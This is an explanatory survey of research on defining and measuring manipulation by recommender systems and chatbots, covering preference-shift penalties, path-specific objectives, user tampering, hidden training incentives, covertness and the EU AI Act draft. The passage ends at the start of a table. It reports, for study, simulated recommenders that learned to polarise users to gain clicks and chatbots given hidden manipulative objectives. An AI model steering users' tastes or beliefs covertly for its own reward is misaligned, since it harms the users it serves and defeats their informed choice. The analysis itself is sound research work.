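In their 2022 paper on penalising preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues apply this comparison to users' tastes. Designers list some ways tastes might change that they trust, called "safe shifts", and flag any recommender that would take users far from them. This way, they don't have to define a bad change. The list will leave out many harmless changes, so a flag is only a reason to investigate.

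The simplest safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences, the baseline used in Zhu and colleagues' Preference Shift. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude". Their other candidate is the natural preference shift, which is ideally the change a user would undergo if she knew everything in the catalogue and had full control over how her tastes developed. Nobody can observe such a user, so Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random slates.

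Random slates remove the recommender's steering, but they are a doubtful substitute for having no recommender. Without one, Ana would search for something, ask a friend or go to bed, not watch random videos. Random slates also reflect the catalogue, so if a third of the videos are about gambling, a third of her "natural" recommendations will be too.

To measure how far a recommender takes users from a safe shift, the researchers use

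$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T})=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

The policy $\pi$ is the recommender's rule for choosing slates, and $t$ counts the rounds from 0 to $T$. The vector $x_t^{\pi}$ describes the item the user picks in round $t$. Her preferences in that round are $u_t^{\pi}$ under the recommender and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ under the safe shift. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. The formula measures how much more the user values the items she picks than she would have valued them with the safe preferences.

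The first component of each vector stands for cooking and the second for woodworking. Ana began with preferences (1, 0) and now has (0.6, 0.8), but random slates would have left her at (0.96, 0.28). A woodworking video, (0, 1), is worth 0.8 to her now and would have been worth 0.28, so it adds 0.52 to $D$, the distance from her natural shift. A cooking video, (1, 0), adds 0.6 − 0.96 = −0.36. $D$ depends on which videos Ana watches, and it can be negative if she enjoys them less than she would have after random slates, so it isn't a distance in the usual sense.

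The penalised objective subtracts both distances, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, from the engagement that the recommender would otherwise maximise. Collecting terms and rescaling gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}\left(u_t^{\pi}+\nu_1'\,u_0+\nu_2'\,u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right)\right],$$

where $u_0$ stands for the user's initial preferences, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those she would have had with random slates, and $\nu_i'=\nu_i/(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$. The recommender earns its reward by suggesting videos that three versions of Ana would value, namely the person she has become, the person she was at the start and the person she would have become with random slates. The researchers gave all three equal weight. The woodworking video then scores 0.8 + 0 + 0.28 = 1.08 and the cooking video 0.6 + 1 + 0.96 = 2.56, although Ana currently prefers woodworking.

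### What the simulation found

The researchers tested this on simulated users. They trained some recommenders by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise total reward over a sequence of recommendations. Others were "myopic" and maximised only the reward from the next choice. In the main test, the researchers had "oracle" access, meaning that the recommenders could train directly on the simulated users and the scores used the users' true preferences. The table shows the average total value of the items users chose.

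| Judged by | Myopic, unpenalised | Reinforcement learning, unpenalised | Myopic, penalised | Reinforcement learning, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preference shifts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Unpenalised reinforcement learning got the most engagement, though users with their original tastes would have found its recommendations worthless on balance. The penalty made the recommendations worthwhile by those original tastes, but it cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is more than the "slightly lower engagement" the researchers describe.

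The simulated users' tastes had moved somewhat, and with the penalty, reinforcement learning scored higher on their initial preferences (6.21) than on their current ones (5.28). The distance $D$ from their initial preferences was therefore about −0.9.

These results depend heavily on how the researchers designed the simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. Users choose more predictably near 80 degrees, and much more predictably near 270, so a recommender gets more engagement from users in those regions. After each slate, users expect later slates to exaggerate whatever was most common in it, and they tend to adopt tastes that those slates would satisfy more easily. With random slates, most users drifted towards 80 degrees, while reinforcement learning drove them to 270.

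Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive to change people. Their experiment shows that the penalty can work where the problem exists, but not how common the problem is. It is also unsurprising that a system trained on the sum of three scores does well on that sum. The researchers judged separately whether a high sum was good for users, by looking at where the users' tastes ended up.

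A real company can't see its users' true preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of slates and choices. Recommenders trained on this model still did far better with the penalty, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the model overestimated the scores of unpenalised systems. It estimated that the one in the table would score 2.05 against natural shifts, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, which helps a designer choose between them, but an auditor using it to check whether one existing system was safe would have got the wrong answer.

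The forecast's starting date also matters. After three months on the service, Ana's tastes already reflect its influence, so a forecast that starts from today treats that influence as part of the baseline. The researchers therefore propose a second model that infers a user's tastes on the first day from her history, then predicts how they would have developed with random slates. In their tests, these estimates were generally less accurate than forecasts from the present.

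### Why neither baseline is safe

A heavy enough penalty for leaving the initial preferences would produce a recommender that "actively tries to keep the user preferences static", which Carroll and colleagues don't want. As $\nu_1$ approaches one, with no other penalty, the term for current preferences disappears and the service is rewarded only for what Ana would have valued on the first evening, when she found jazz shapeless. Every jazz recording would count against the service for as long as she used it, no matter how much she came to love the music.

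Judging a system by initial preferences doesn't reliably keep people as they are, either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep encouraging him while he is miserable, to satisfy a wish he no longer has.

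Natural shifts are a better baseline for Ana's boredom with cooking, because a service isn't penalized for letting her move on at her own pace. They don't help Derek, because he would never have become a poet without the assistant. His natural preferences therefore still include the wish to be one, and the assistant still has an incentive to push him.

A natural shift may also be bad in itself. In the simulation, nothing made 80 degrees a good place to end up. A lonely man might drift towards gambling videos on his own, and a service that interested him in a local football club instead would be moving him away from his natural course. Carroll and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that using this baseline means giving up on helping people improve beyond it. That limitation may be acceptable in a penalty that designers use as a precaution, but a definition of manipulation based on the baseline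 would be wrong, because it would count steering the man towards the football club as manipulation.

### Removing the reward for changing people

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to train the system so that it gains nothing by changing certain parts of the user's state, rather than to keep users close to a baseline. They call a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

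Training a recommender normally counts all the clicks a recommendation leads to, including those it gains by changing the user. A path-specific objective leaves out effects that pass through the delicate part of the system, which here is the user's taste. Showing Ana woodworking tonight might bring 0.3 expected clicks, compared with 0.5 for cooking. If woodworking also shifts her taste so that she clicks 0.9 times tomorrow instead of 0.5, ordinary training favours woodworking, by 1.2 to 1.0. A path-specific objective calculates tomorrow's clicks as if her taste had followed its default course, so woodworking scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, less than cooking's 1.0.

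If Ana takes up woodworking because of a friend, the service can respond to her new taste. The researchers illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. An ordinary agent pushes a pedestrian into a river to clear a short cut and earns a reward of 10. A path-specific agent takes the long way round for a reward of 1, but it will use the short cut if the pedestrian is already in the river by accident.

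This method also needs a baseline, so someone has to specify how Ana's taste would develop by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would have happened under a trusted recommender, using a rule for how tastes usually develop, or holding her taste fixed at its current value. They tried all three in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy.

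None of them stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the researchers had built the simulated users to like what they were shown. The method is safe only if the delicate state is what they call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do damage. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. The experiments on X in the previous section give some reason to doubt this, because reordering posts for a week changed how warmly people felt towards the other party. The result for random recommendations also matters for natural preference shifts, since in a simulation like this one even a random recommender influences preferences.

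Choosing the delicate parts is hard. In the simulation, tastes are delicate but loyalty isn't, on the reasoning that a service may fairly win loyalty by being good. However, a service can also build loyalty through habit, and a system allowed to profit from loyalty has no incentive to distinguish users who appreciate the service from users who can't stop using it. Even a service that couldn't profit from changing Ana's tastes might wait until she was tired to show her expensive chisels.

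Protecting everything in Ana's mind would go too far. If a review taught her to recognise a dangerous saw, the service would get no credit for the better choices she made afterwards, because those choices depend on what she learned. Farquhar and colleagues call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision", and note that it is often unclear how to divide a real person's mind into separate variables.

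### Preferences about preferences

Ashton and Franklin think that all of these proposals leave out something essential, the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben start watching poker videos, and each comes to like them more, going from 20 to 80 out of 100. With random slates, both would have reached 25. Ana has wanted for years to enjoy the game her father plays. Ben gave up gambling last year and wishes that the videos bored him. Their shifts are the same size whether measured from 20 or from 25, and a path-specific objective that protected their tastes would treat them identically. Because their meta-preferences differ, Ana has what Ashton and Franklin call a "righteous pleasure", while Ben has a guilty pleasure.

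Someone can be slightly ashamed of loving reality television and have no wish to stop, so Ashton and Franklin treat preferences about one's future tastes separately from guilt about current ones. People also have preferences about how their tastes change. Ana may be pleased that she now enjoys poker and still object if she learns that the service gave her that taste by playing one clip after another when she was too tired to choose.

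Ashton and Franklin's suggested remedy is to ask users for permission. If a recommender could predict how a video would change a user's tastes, it could tell her before she watched it, much as film ratings warn viewers about what a film contains. It could also show her what it has inferred about her tastes, such as that she likes 1970s musicals, and let her correct it.

A film rating works because one film can upset a viewer, but tastes usually change through many small steps. In the example from Dean and Morgenstern's model, thirty videos turned Ana's lukewarm liking for woodworking into a strong one, and no single video raised it by as much as 0.04 on a scale that ends at 1. A warning on each video would be absurd, so the service would have to ask about the overall direction, which neither Ana nor the service may know early on.

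Meta-preferences explain the poker case better than either baseline does. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change the meta-preferences first. It could show Ben cheerful former addicts who claim to play in moderation, for example, and then change his tastes with his full approval. Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they don't know how hard they are for a recommender to shift. An auditor could check Ben's tastes against the meta-preferences he had before he joined, but that would apply the initial baseline to meta-preferences, so the objection to freezing people as they are would apply again.

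Meta-preferences can also conflict over time without any manipulation. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a woman with health problems who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are about which of her desires the assistant should serve. The earlier one shouldn't automatically take priority, even if it sounds more considered, because people sometimes make resolutions in a panic and sensibly abandon them. Some experiences change a person's standards altogether. Ashton and Franklin mention chronic illness, which may lead someone to judge her old ambitions, and her old wishes about them, quite differently.

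A third problem is that there are some meta-preferences a platform shouldn't satisfy. A person with an eating disorder may sincerely want to be disgusted by food. A video service that helped her feel that way would satisfy her meta-preference but do her serious harm. Carroll and colleagues raise a similar worry about a therapy chatbot that learns its goals from a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. Such services arguably harm people without manipulating them. If so, a user's approval can count against a charge of manipulation, but it doesn't show that the service behaved well.

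### When the judge changes too

Carroll and colleagues (2024) state these disagreements as a general problem. In their model, a person's state of mind $\theta$ determines how she evaluates what happens, and the system's actions can change $\theta$. A designer therefore has to choose which state of mind to use when evaluating those actions. They compare eight answers, several of which correspond to proposals described above.

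| Who judges each moment | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user as she is at that moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The user as she is at the end | Ignores her earlier objections |
| The user as she was at the start | Can lock her in, or make her miserable like Derek |
| The user as she would have become without the system | Gives the system no credit for improving on that course |
| The user at that moment, with any departure from her natural course ruled out | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
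| The user at that moment, with later moments ignored | Weakens the system and still allows tricks such as clickbait |
| The user in a state that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to decide who she should be |
| Every version of the user that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

They argue that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks belongs in the first row, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one, so its total from converting him is positive from the third exposure onwards. The original Bob and the converted Bob each prefer a system that the other rejects.

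Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with exactly the same numbers. If the story is about mathematics instead of conspiracy theories, and a boy hates it until he understands it, many readers will side with the boy after he has changed. Since the numbers are the same, no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two stories. This supports Ashton and Franklin's claim that causal analysis isn't enough. It also suggests that asking users won't always settle the matter, since the boy may not want to like mathematics until he does.

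The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal. A policy $\pi$ is "unambiguously desirable" if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every reachable }\theta,$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the total value that a person in state $\theta$ expects and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing. This would allow Ana's poker videos if every Ana whom the service could produce judged them at least as good as having no service. It would rule out Ben's, because the Ben who has just given up gambling objects.

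The condition is strict because any version of the user that recommendations could produce can veto them. If some sequence of videos could turn Ana against card games, that version of her might reject the poker videos, even if the service never intended to show her that sequence. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets the condition. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a recommender. It could mean showing an empty page, a chronological list or a random slate, and each could lead to a different verdict.

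Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer, but they remain "cautiously optimistic" because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. A woodworking teacher doesn't know which future version of Ana she should try to please, but she can tell Ana what she is trying to do, and Ana can ask her to stop.

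## Definitions by incentive, intent and covertness

The woodworking teacher isn't manipulating Ana, even if Ana's tastes change a great deal, because the teacher is open about what she is trying to do. This suggests defining manipulation by how and why a person changes rather than by how much. Carroll and colleagues identify four conditions that such definitions use: an incentive to change the person, an intent to do so, covertness and harm. The previous section covered harm. Each of the other three captures something people object to in manipulation, but each also misclassifies some cases.

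### An incentive to change the user

In this literature, a system has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so would increase its reward in training, whether or not it learns to do so. A recommender that is rewarded for every click has an incentive to give a user tastes that lead to more clicks, even if nobody at the company has thought of this.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace this incentive in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* using a causal influence diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects. The diagram contains the system's recommendation, its record of recent recommendations and clicks, its reward and the user's hidden interests.

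The hidden interests are needed because the record doesn't fully describe the user. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but she is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

A recommendation can lead to a reward in two ways:

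- recommendation → record of clicks → reward
- recommendation → later interests → later record of clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to earn rewards by showing Ana videos that she already likes. Because the path to its reward runs through her interests, the system could also earn more by changing what she likes. Researchers say there is an instrumental control incentive on any variable that lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward. The path shows only that the system might gain by affecting Ana's interests. If some change in them would actually increase its reward, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable".

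The best argument for including incentives in a definition is that designers can look for them before a system harms anyone. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. But the diagram requires people to divide Ana's mind into separate variables, a difficulty that Farquhar and colleagues also noted. The system also may not represent her in those terms.

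### A recommender that polarises its users

To test whether an algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a service that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each of the five simulated users has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing articles and 10% for the other two kinds, while the centrist starts at 40% for centrist articles and 20% for the other two.

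When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than one, though the chance can't exceed 75%. This rule simplifies a finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 0.40 to 0.44, so the loss pays for itself after eight of them. After seven right-wing articles the chance reaches the ceiling of 0.75. A recommender that shows seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones can expect

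$$7(0.1)+23(0.75)=17.95$$

clicks, compared with 12 for one that shows only left-wing articles.

The researchers trained a recommender by Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, and ran 10,000 sessions with each user. For left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of each session identifying their politics, then showed mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse for right-wing users. The centrist, whom no article could polarise, saw mostly centrist articles. The same pattern appeared after retraining and with users not included in training.

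As in the earlier simulations, the researchers built the weakness into the users, so the results don't show how common it is on real platforms. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy. The deep-learning versions used in industry have no such guarantee and might learn a harmless strategy instead.

For comparison, the researchers tested a simple rule that recommends ten random articles and then keeps to the source with the best click rate so far. It earned similar rewards to the algorithm, which they take as a sign that the algorithm tends towards the unsafe strategy even when others would do about as well. However, roughly a third of the random articles come from the opposing side, so the simple rule also polarises users, which probably accounts for some of its reward.

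Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The simple rule would be the same in both worlds, so it doesn't exploit user tampering by this definition, even though its users become more polarised.

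The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulation, because nobody can retrain a recommender on real people whose tastes never change. Training is partly random, so two runs in the same world could produce different recommendations. An auditor would have to separate those differences from the ones due to tampering.

### Incentives that training can uncover

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as changes in a recommender's users. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users, or by changing them until they are easier to predict. Krueger et al. regard changing the users as a form of cheating in news recommendation.

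In one account, an incentive for a behaviour is present if that behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a system that would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden from one that wouldn't. A system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Rewarding the system only for the next click seems to hide the incentive, because the system then gains nothing from its later effects on the user. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a small game. On each turn the system either cooperates, which loses it half a point immediately and gains it one point on the next turn, or defects, which has neither effect. A system that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

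The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of the system side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. In large populations, the copies often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher when the procedure compared them, so the procedure kept them.

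Something similar could happen at a video service that trains several models to predict the next click, tries each for a month and keeps the one with the best results. A model that happens to make its users more predictable has an advantage, though the service never rewarded it for changing them. Carroll and colleagues raise the same concern about the ordinary cycle of retraining and adjusting recommenders.

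Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing a topic made users more interested in it. Over 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and by a larger amount. Only systems with an accuracy above 60% caused this additional change, and less accurate systems caused less change than ordinary training did. The researchers tried rotating the systems among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects. This worked in the small game but not in the news simulation.

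These experiments support examining the whole training process for incentives, not just the reward. But an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. It isn't necessary either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random initial settings could, with extremely low probability, behave in a maximally manipulative way before learning anything.

### Treating all intentional influence as manipulation

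Counting all intentional influence as manipulation is one way to avoid arguing about which influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues attribute this view to Kasirzadeh and Evans and to Krueger and colleagues. This is a reasonable reading of Kasirzadeh and Evans, whose definition covers any learned use of the user's changing preferences, though they call this tampering. It fits Krueger and colleagues less well, because they write that the changes an algorithm causes aren't inherently bad and that designers shouldn't prevent preference changes that result from good arguments or evidence. The attribution is surprising because David Krueger co-wrote both that paper and the survey by Carroll and colleagues.

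There is still a case for a rule against all intentional influence. If a company may influence users only for their own good, it has a financial reason to conclude that its influence is good for them. Under a full ban, it could not use that conclusion to justify influencing them.

But the rule would also prohibit the tutoring system mentioned earlier, which chooses the order of maths exercises. Suppose the system receives a reward for each correct answer a pupil gives on an end-of-month test. The exercises affect what the pupil understands, which affects the test answers and therefore the reward, so the causal diagram has the same shape as the recommender's. If the exercises had no effect on understanding, every order would lead to the same expected test score, and training would not favour any of them. The tutor therefore exploits its influence on pupils in the sense that Kasirzadeh and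 Evans define.

A defender could reply that a tutor is allowed to change what pupils understand, whereas a recommender isn't allowed to change what Ana likes. This is sensible, but we must again decide which parts of a person are delicate. The details of the reward also matter. A tutor rewarded according to pupils' ratings of their lessons might learn to make them overconfident, while one rewarded for correctly predicting their answers might learn to set exercises so difficult that they always fail.

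### Intent without a human mind

Most people wouldn't say a recommender has human aims, so Carroll and colleagues define intent by behaviour. Under their definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective.

The survey also describes a more detailed definition of intent, which its co-author Hal Ashton based on criminal law. Under this definition, a system intends a result if it has other options, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

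The polarising recommender is a borderline case. When it showed right-wing articles to left-wing users, it had alternatives and had learned that this choice led to more rewards later. But it could observe only clicks, not polarisation, and it had no explicit model of the user. Under Ashton's conditions, it arguably intended the later clicks but not the polarisation that produced them.

Marcia Baron's account of human manipulators, which Carroll and colleagues also discuss, fits better. She argues that people can manipulate others without being aware that they intend to, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. Similarly, the recommender was trained to get clicks, and nothing in its training limited what it did to users to get them.

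A practical test of intent is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could retrain the polarising recommender on users whose politics never change. If it stopped showing left-wing users right-wing articles, that would be good evidence that it had shown those articles because of their effect on users' politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans use essentially the same comparison in their definition.

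A definition based on the designer's intent would cover the recommenders in Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), but miss the one built by Kasirzadeh and Evans. Sparr deliberately rewarded simulated recommenders for influencing users' political beliefs. Kasirzadeh and Evans rewarded their recommender only for clicks, and it learned to polarise users to get more of them.

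A definition without an intent condition would include accidents. Recommenders have to test items whose appeal is still unknown, so some occasionally choose items at random. Suppose a random slate shows Ben, the former gambler, poker videos, and he starts playing again. The slate harmed him, he didn't know why he saw it, and the system had an incentive to keep him watching. But the system chose the videos at random, not for their effect on him. Carroll and colleagues use this kind of exploration to argue that a definition based only on incentive, covertness and harm would be too broad.

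An accidental effect can become a pattern when the system learns from it. If Ben clicks on a poker video, the system may show him more poker the next week because of that click. It's hard to say when chance becomes intent, and Carroll and colleagues report no agreement on a threshold.

The company also bears some responsibility for the accident. If a million people each see one slate an evening, about 10,000 of those slates will be random. Staff can predict that a few of the random slates will reach people like Ben, so failing to protect those people may be negligent even if it isn't manipulative.

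### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting her decision.

Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are usually open. A shop assistant who tells Ana that good chisels last longer gives her a reason she can evaluate. A robber who threatens her leaves her only one reasonable choice. In both cases she knows what the other person is doing, whereas people often discover manipulation only afterwards, if at all.

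The argument for including covertness in the definition is that people can adjust for influences they know about. If Ana knows that the shop promotes expensive tools when she is tired, she can wait until morning to buy anything. She can't resist or consent to an influence she doesn't notice.

Susser and colleagues count both deception and the hidden exploitation of cognitive biases, such as anchoring, as manipulation. They consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this relies on a bias that diners don't notice. They don't say the same of nutrition labels, which help people make informed decisions. By the same reasoning, a list of recommendations that relies on people's habit of choosing the first item may be manipulative, but labeling a video as sponsored isn't. Susser and colleagues also allow that a greater benefit can sometimes justify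 manipulation.

It is less clear how much a person must be unaware of. Most people know that a video service personalises its recommendations, but Ana probably doesn't know why a particular video came first tonight. Asking her what she noticed may not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself can prompt people to say a system influenced them. Even the designers may not understand everything a system does.

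Covertness isn't sufficient for manipulation either. In the X experiment, most participants didn't notice that researchers had reordered their feeds, whether the change made them warmer or colder towards the other party. If unnoticed influence were enough, both kinds of reordering would be manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This seems to leave out some common experiences. Ana may know that autoplay keeps her up and wish it didn't, yet still watch another episode. Autoplay hasn't persuaded her that staying up is a good idea, and it isn't coercing her either, because she could turn it off.

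### Manipulation in plain sight

The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the covertness condition. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), he discusses Anne Barnhill's example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel very guilty and thinks she should feel that way. Janice cancels the trip.

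Klenk considers this manipulation even though it is entirely open. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who seem to use guilt openly have usually tried and failed to hide it. Strictly speaking, they would call this only attempted manipulation. That doesn't fit Mike very well, because he succeeded and doesn't seem to have hidden anything. They could reply that Janice didn't realise how strongly guilt was affecting her. But people often don't realise how strongly an argument or a friend's enthusiasm affects them, so this reply would make much ordinary persuasion count as covert.

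Klenk gives another example, from Moti Gorin, in which the harm is more obvious. A man competing with a colleague for a promotion knows she is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her and offers her alcohol, and he does not hide his hope that she will relapse. She eventually relapses and loses the promotion.

Dropping the covertness condition makes manipulation harder to distinguish from other kinds of influence. If someone knowingly and willingly goes along with an influence, it's unclear what is wrong with it, and if they are aware of the influence but don't go along willingly, it begins to look like coercion. Klenk acknowledges that the covertness condition solves this problem neatly, so he needs another way to separate manipulation from other influence.

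Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants the influence to work but doesn't care whether it helps the other person see what reasons they have. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because the earlier word suggested that manipulators were lazy, when many plan very carefully. He gives the example of people who share fake news to signal that they belong to a group, with no aim of revealing reasons.

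Whether Mike is manipulating Janice would then depend on why he keeps mentioning her parents' fear. Their fear is something she might reasonably want to take into account. If Mike mentions it to help her make a good decision, he is persuading her, but if he repeats it all weekend only because guilt works on her, he is manipulating her.

This account may include too much when applied to recommenders. A system trained only on clicks ranks a video highly because Ana is likely to click on it. Whether she has a good reason to watch it affects the ranking only if it affects her clicks. If such a system had introduced her to jazz, its recommendations would be manipulative under this account, even though she came to love the music. A defender might accept this, since the system would have recommended anything else that got as many clicks. But then most recommendations based on engagement would be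 manipulative, and the definition would be little help in deciding which to change.

But indifference can be a matter of degree. A service that also asked users whether videos had been worth their time, and used the answers in its rankings, would be less indifferent than one that counted only clicks. The account also doesn't require the system to have human-like intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post in the same series, focuses on non-accidental influence. This would exclude Ben's random slate without assuming that the algorithm has a plan.

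### Combining conditions in law

A law can require several of these conditions at once. The European Parliament did this in June 2023 in its amendments to Article 5 of the draft AI Act, which Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote and criticise. Companies have to follow the final Act, which may differ, but the draft shows how the conditions can work together. It would have prohibited an AI system if:

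- it used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the objective or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- this caused someone to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken; and
- the result was, or was likely to be, significant harm to that person or others.

This draft is unclear about whether manipulation requires intent. The word "purposefully" suggests that it does, but the next condition, on distorted behaviour, can be met by an effect that nobody aimed for. A recommender that learned to exploit tired customers might therefore meet that condition, while its operator could argue that its techniques weren't purposefully manipulative. The draft explicitly requires covertness only for subliminal techniques.

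Franklin and colleagues suggest identifying purposefully manipulative techniques by incentive, intent and covertness together. They consider covertness a useful but not always reliable indicator, because guilt trips can be manipulative even when people recognise them. They also favour a broad definition of subliminal techniques, covering cases where people are unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works or of its effects. Much of what a recommender does would meet that definition, so the other conditions would have to exclude harmless cases.

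The harm condition would exclude many of them. Ana returned her late-night chisels the next day, so it would be hard to show significant harm, even though the shop had exploited her tiredness. A customer who ran up thousands of pounds of debt in the same way might meet the condition.

A separate provision prohibited systems from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, such as their age, economic situation or predicted personality traits. It required distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal or purposefully manipulative technique. Whether being tired one evening would count as a vulnerability is debatable.

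Gradual changes in taste are hard to regulate with a law that focuses on behaviour. A service might spend months making poker more attractive to Ben before he places a bet. Franklin and colleagues propose that the law cover preferences as well, partly because a system can distort them long before any harmful behaviour follows. A regulator would then need a way to decide which changes count as distortion.

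Evidence may also be hard to obtain. According to Carroll and colleagues, the legal scholar Willis points out that companies personalise advertising so extensively that they may be unable to monitor or reconstruct what each person saw. The same problem could arise with slates. Without a record of what the service showed Ben and when, a court would struggle to establish that the service had exploited him.

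### Measuring hidden influence by changes in belief

Recent studies of chatbots use several of the same conditions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, discussed earlier, focuses on influence that deliberately gets around a person's reasoning. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, instead define AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

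In one experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some saw disclosures during the conversation that identified the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people who saw no disclosures.

The experiment therefore measures a change in belief, although the definition is about covertness. This is reasonable in the experiment, because the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden objective and knew that the objective was harmful. Outside the experiment, good advice could cause the same shift. The figure also doesn't show whether the disclosures work specifically against manipulation, since warnings might make people distrust an honest chatbot too. Adding the same kind of warnings to honest advice would help to test this.

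People who saw the disclosures still shifted about a fifth as much as those who didn't. Some of this remaining shift may not be manipulation under the researchers' definition, because the interface had revealed what the chatbot was trying to do. Measuring covertness separately would help, though covertness comes in degrees. In a preliminary interview, one participant described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

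A study that used preference shift to measure a recommender's covert influence would have the same problem, so it would also need to record what users understood about the recommendations.

### Five cases compared

The verdict on a case can depend on small details, so the table below assumes the following:

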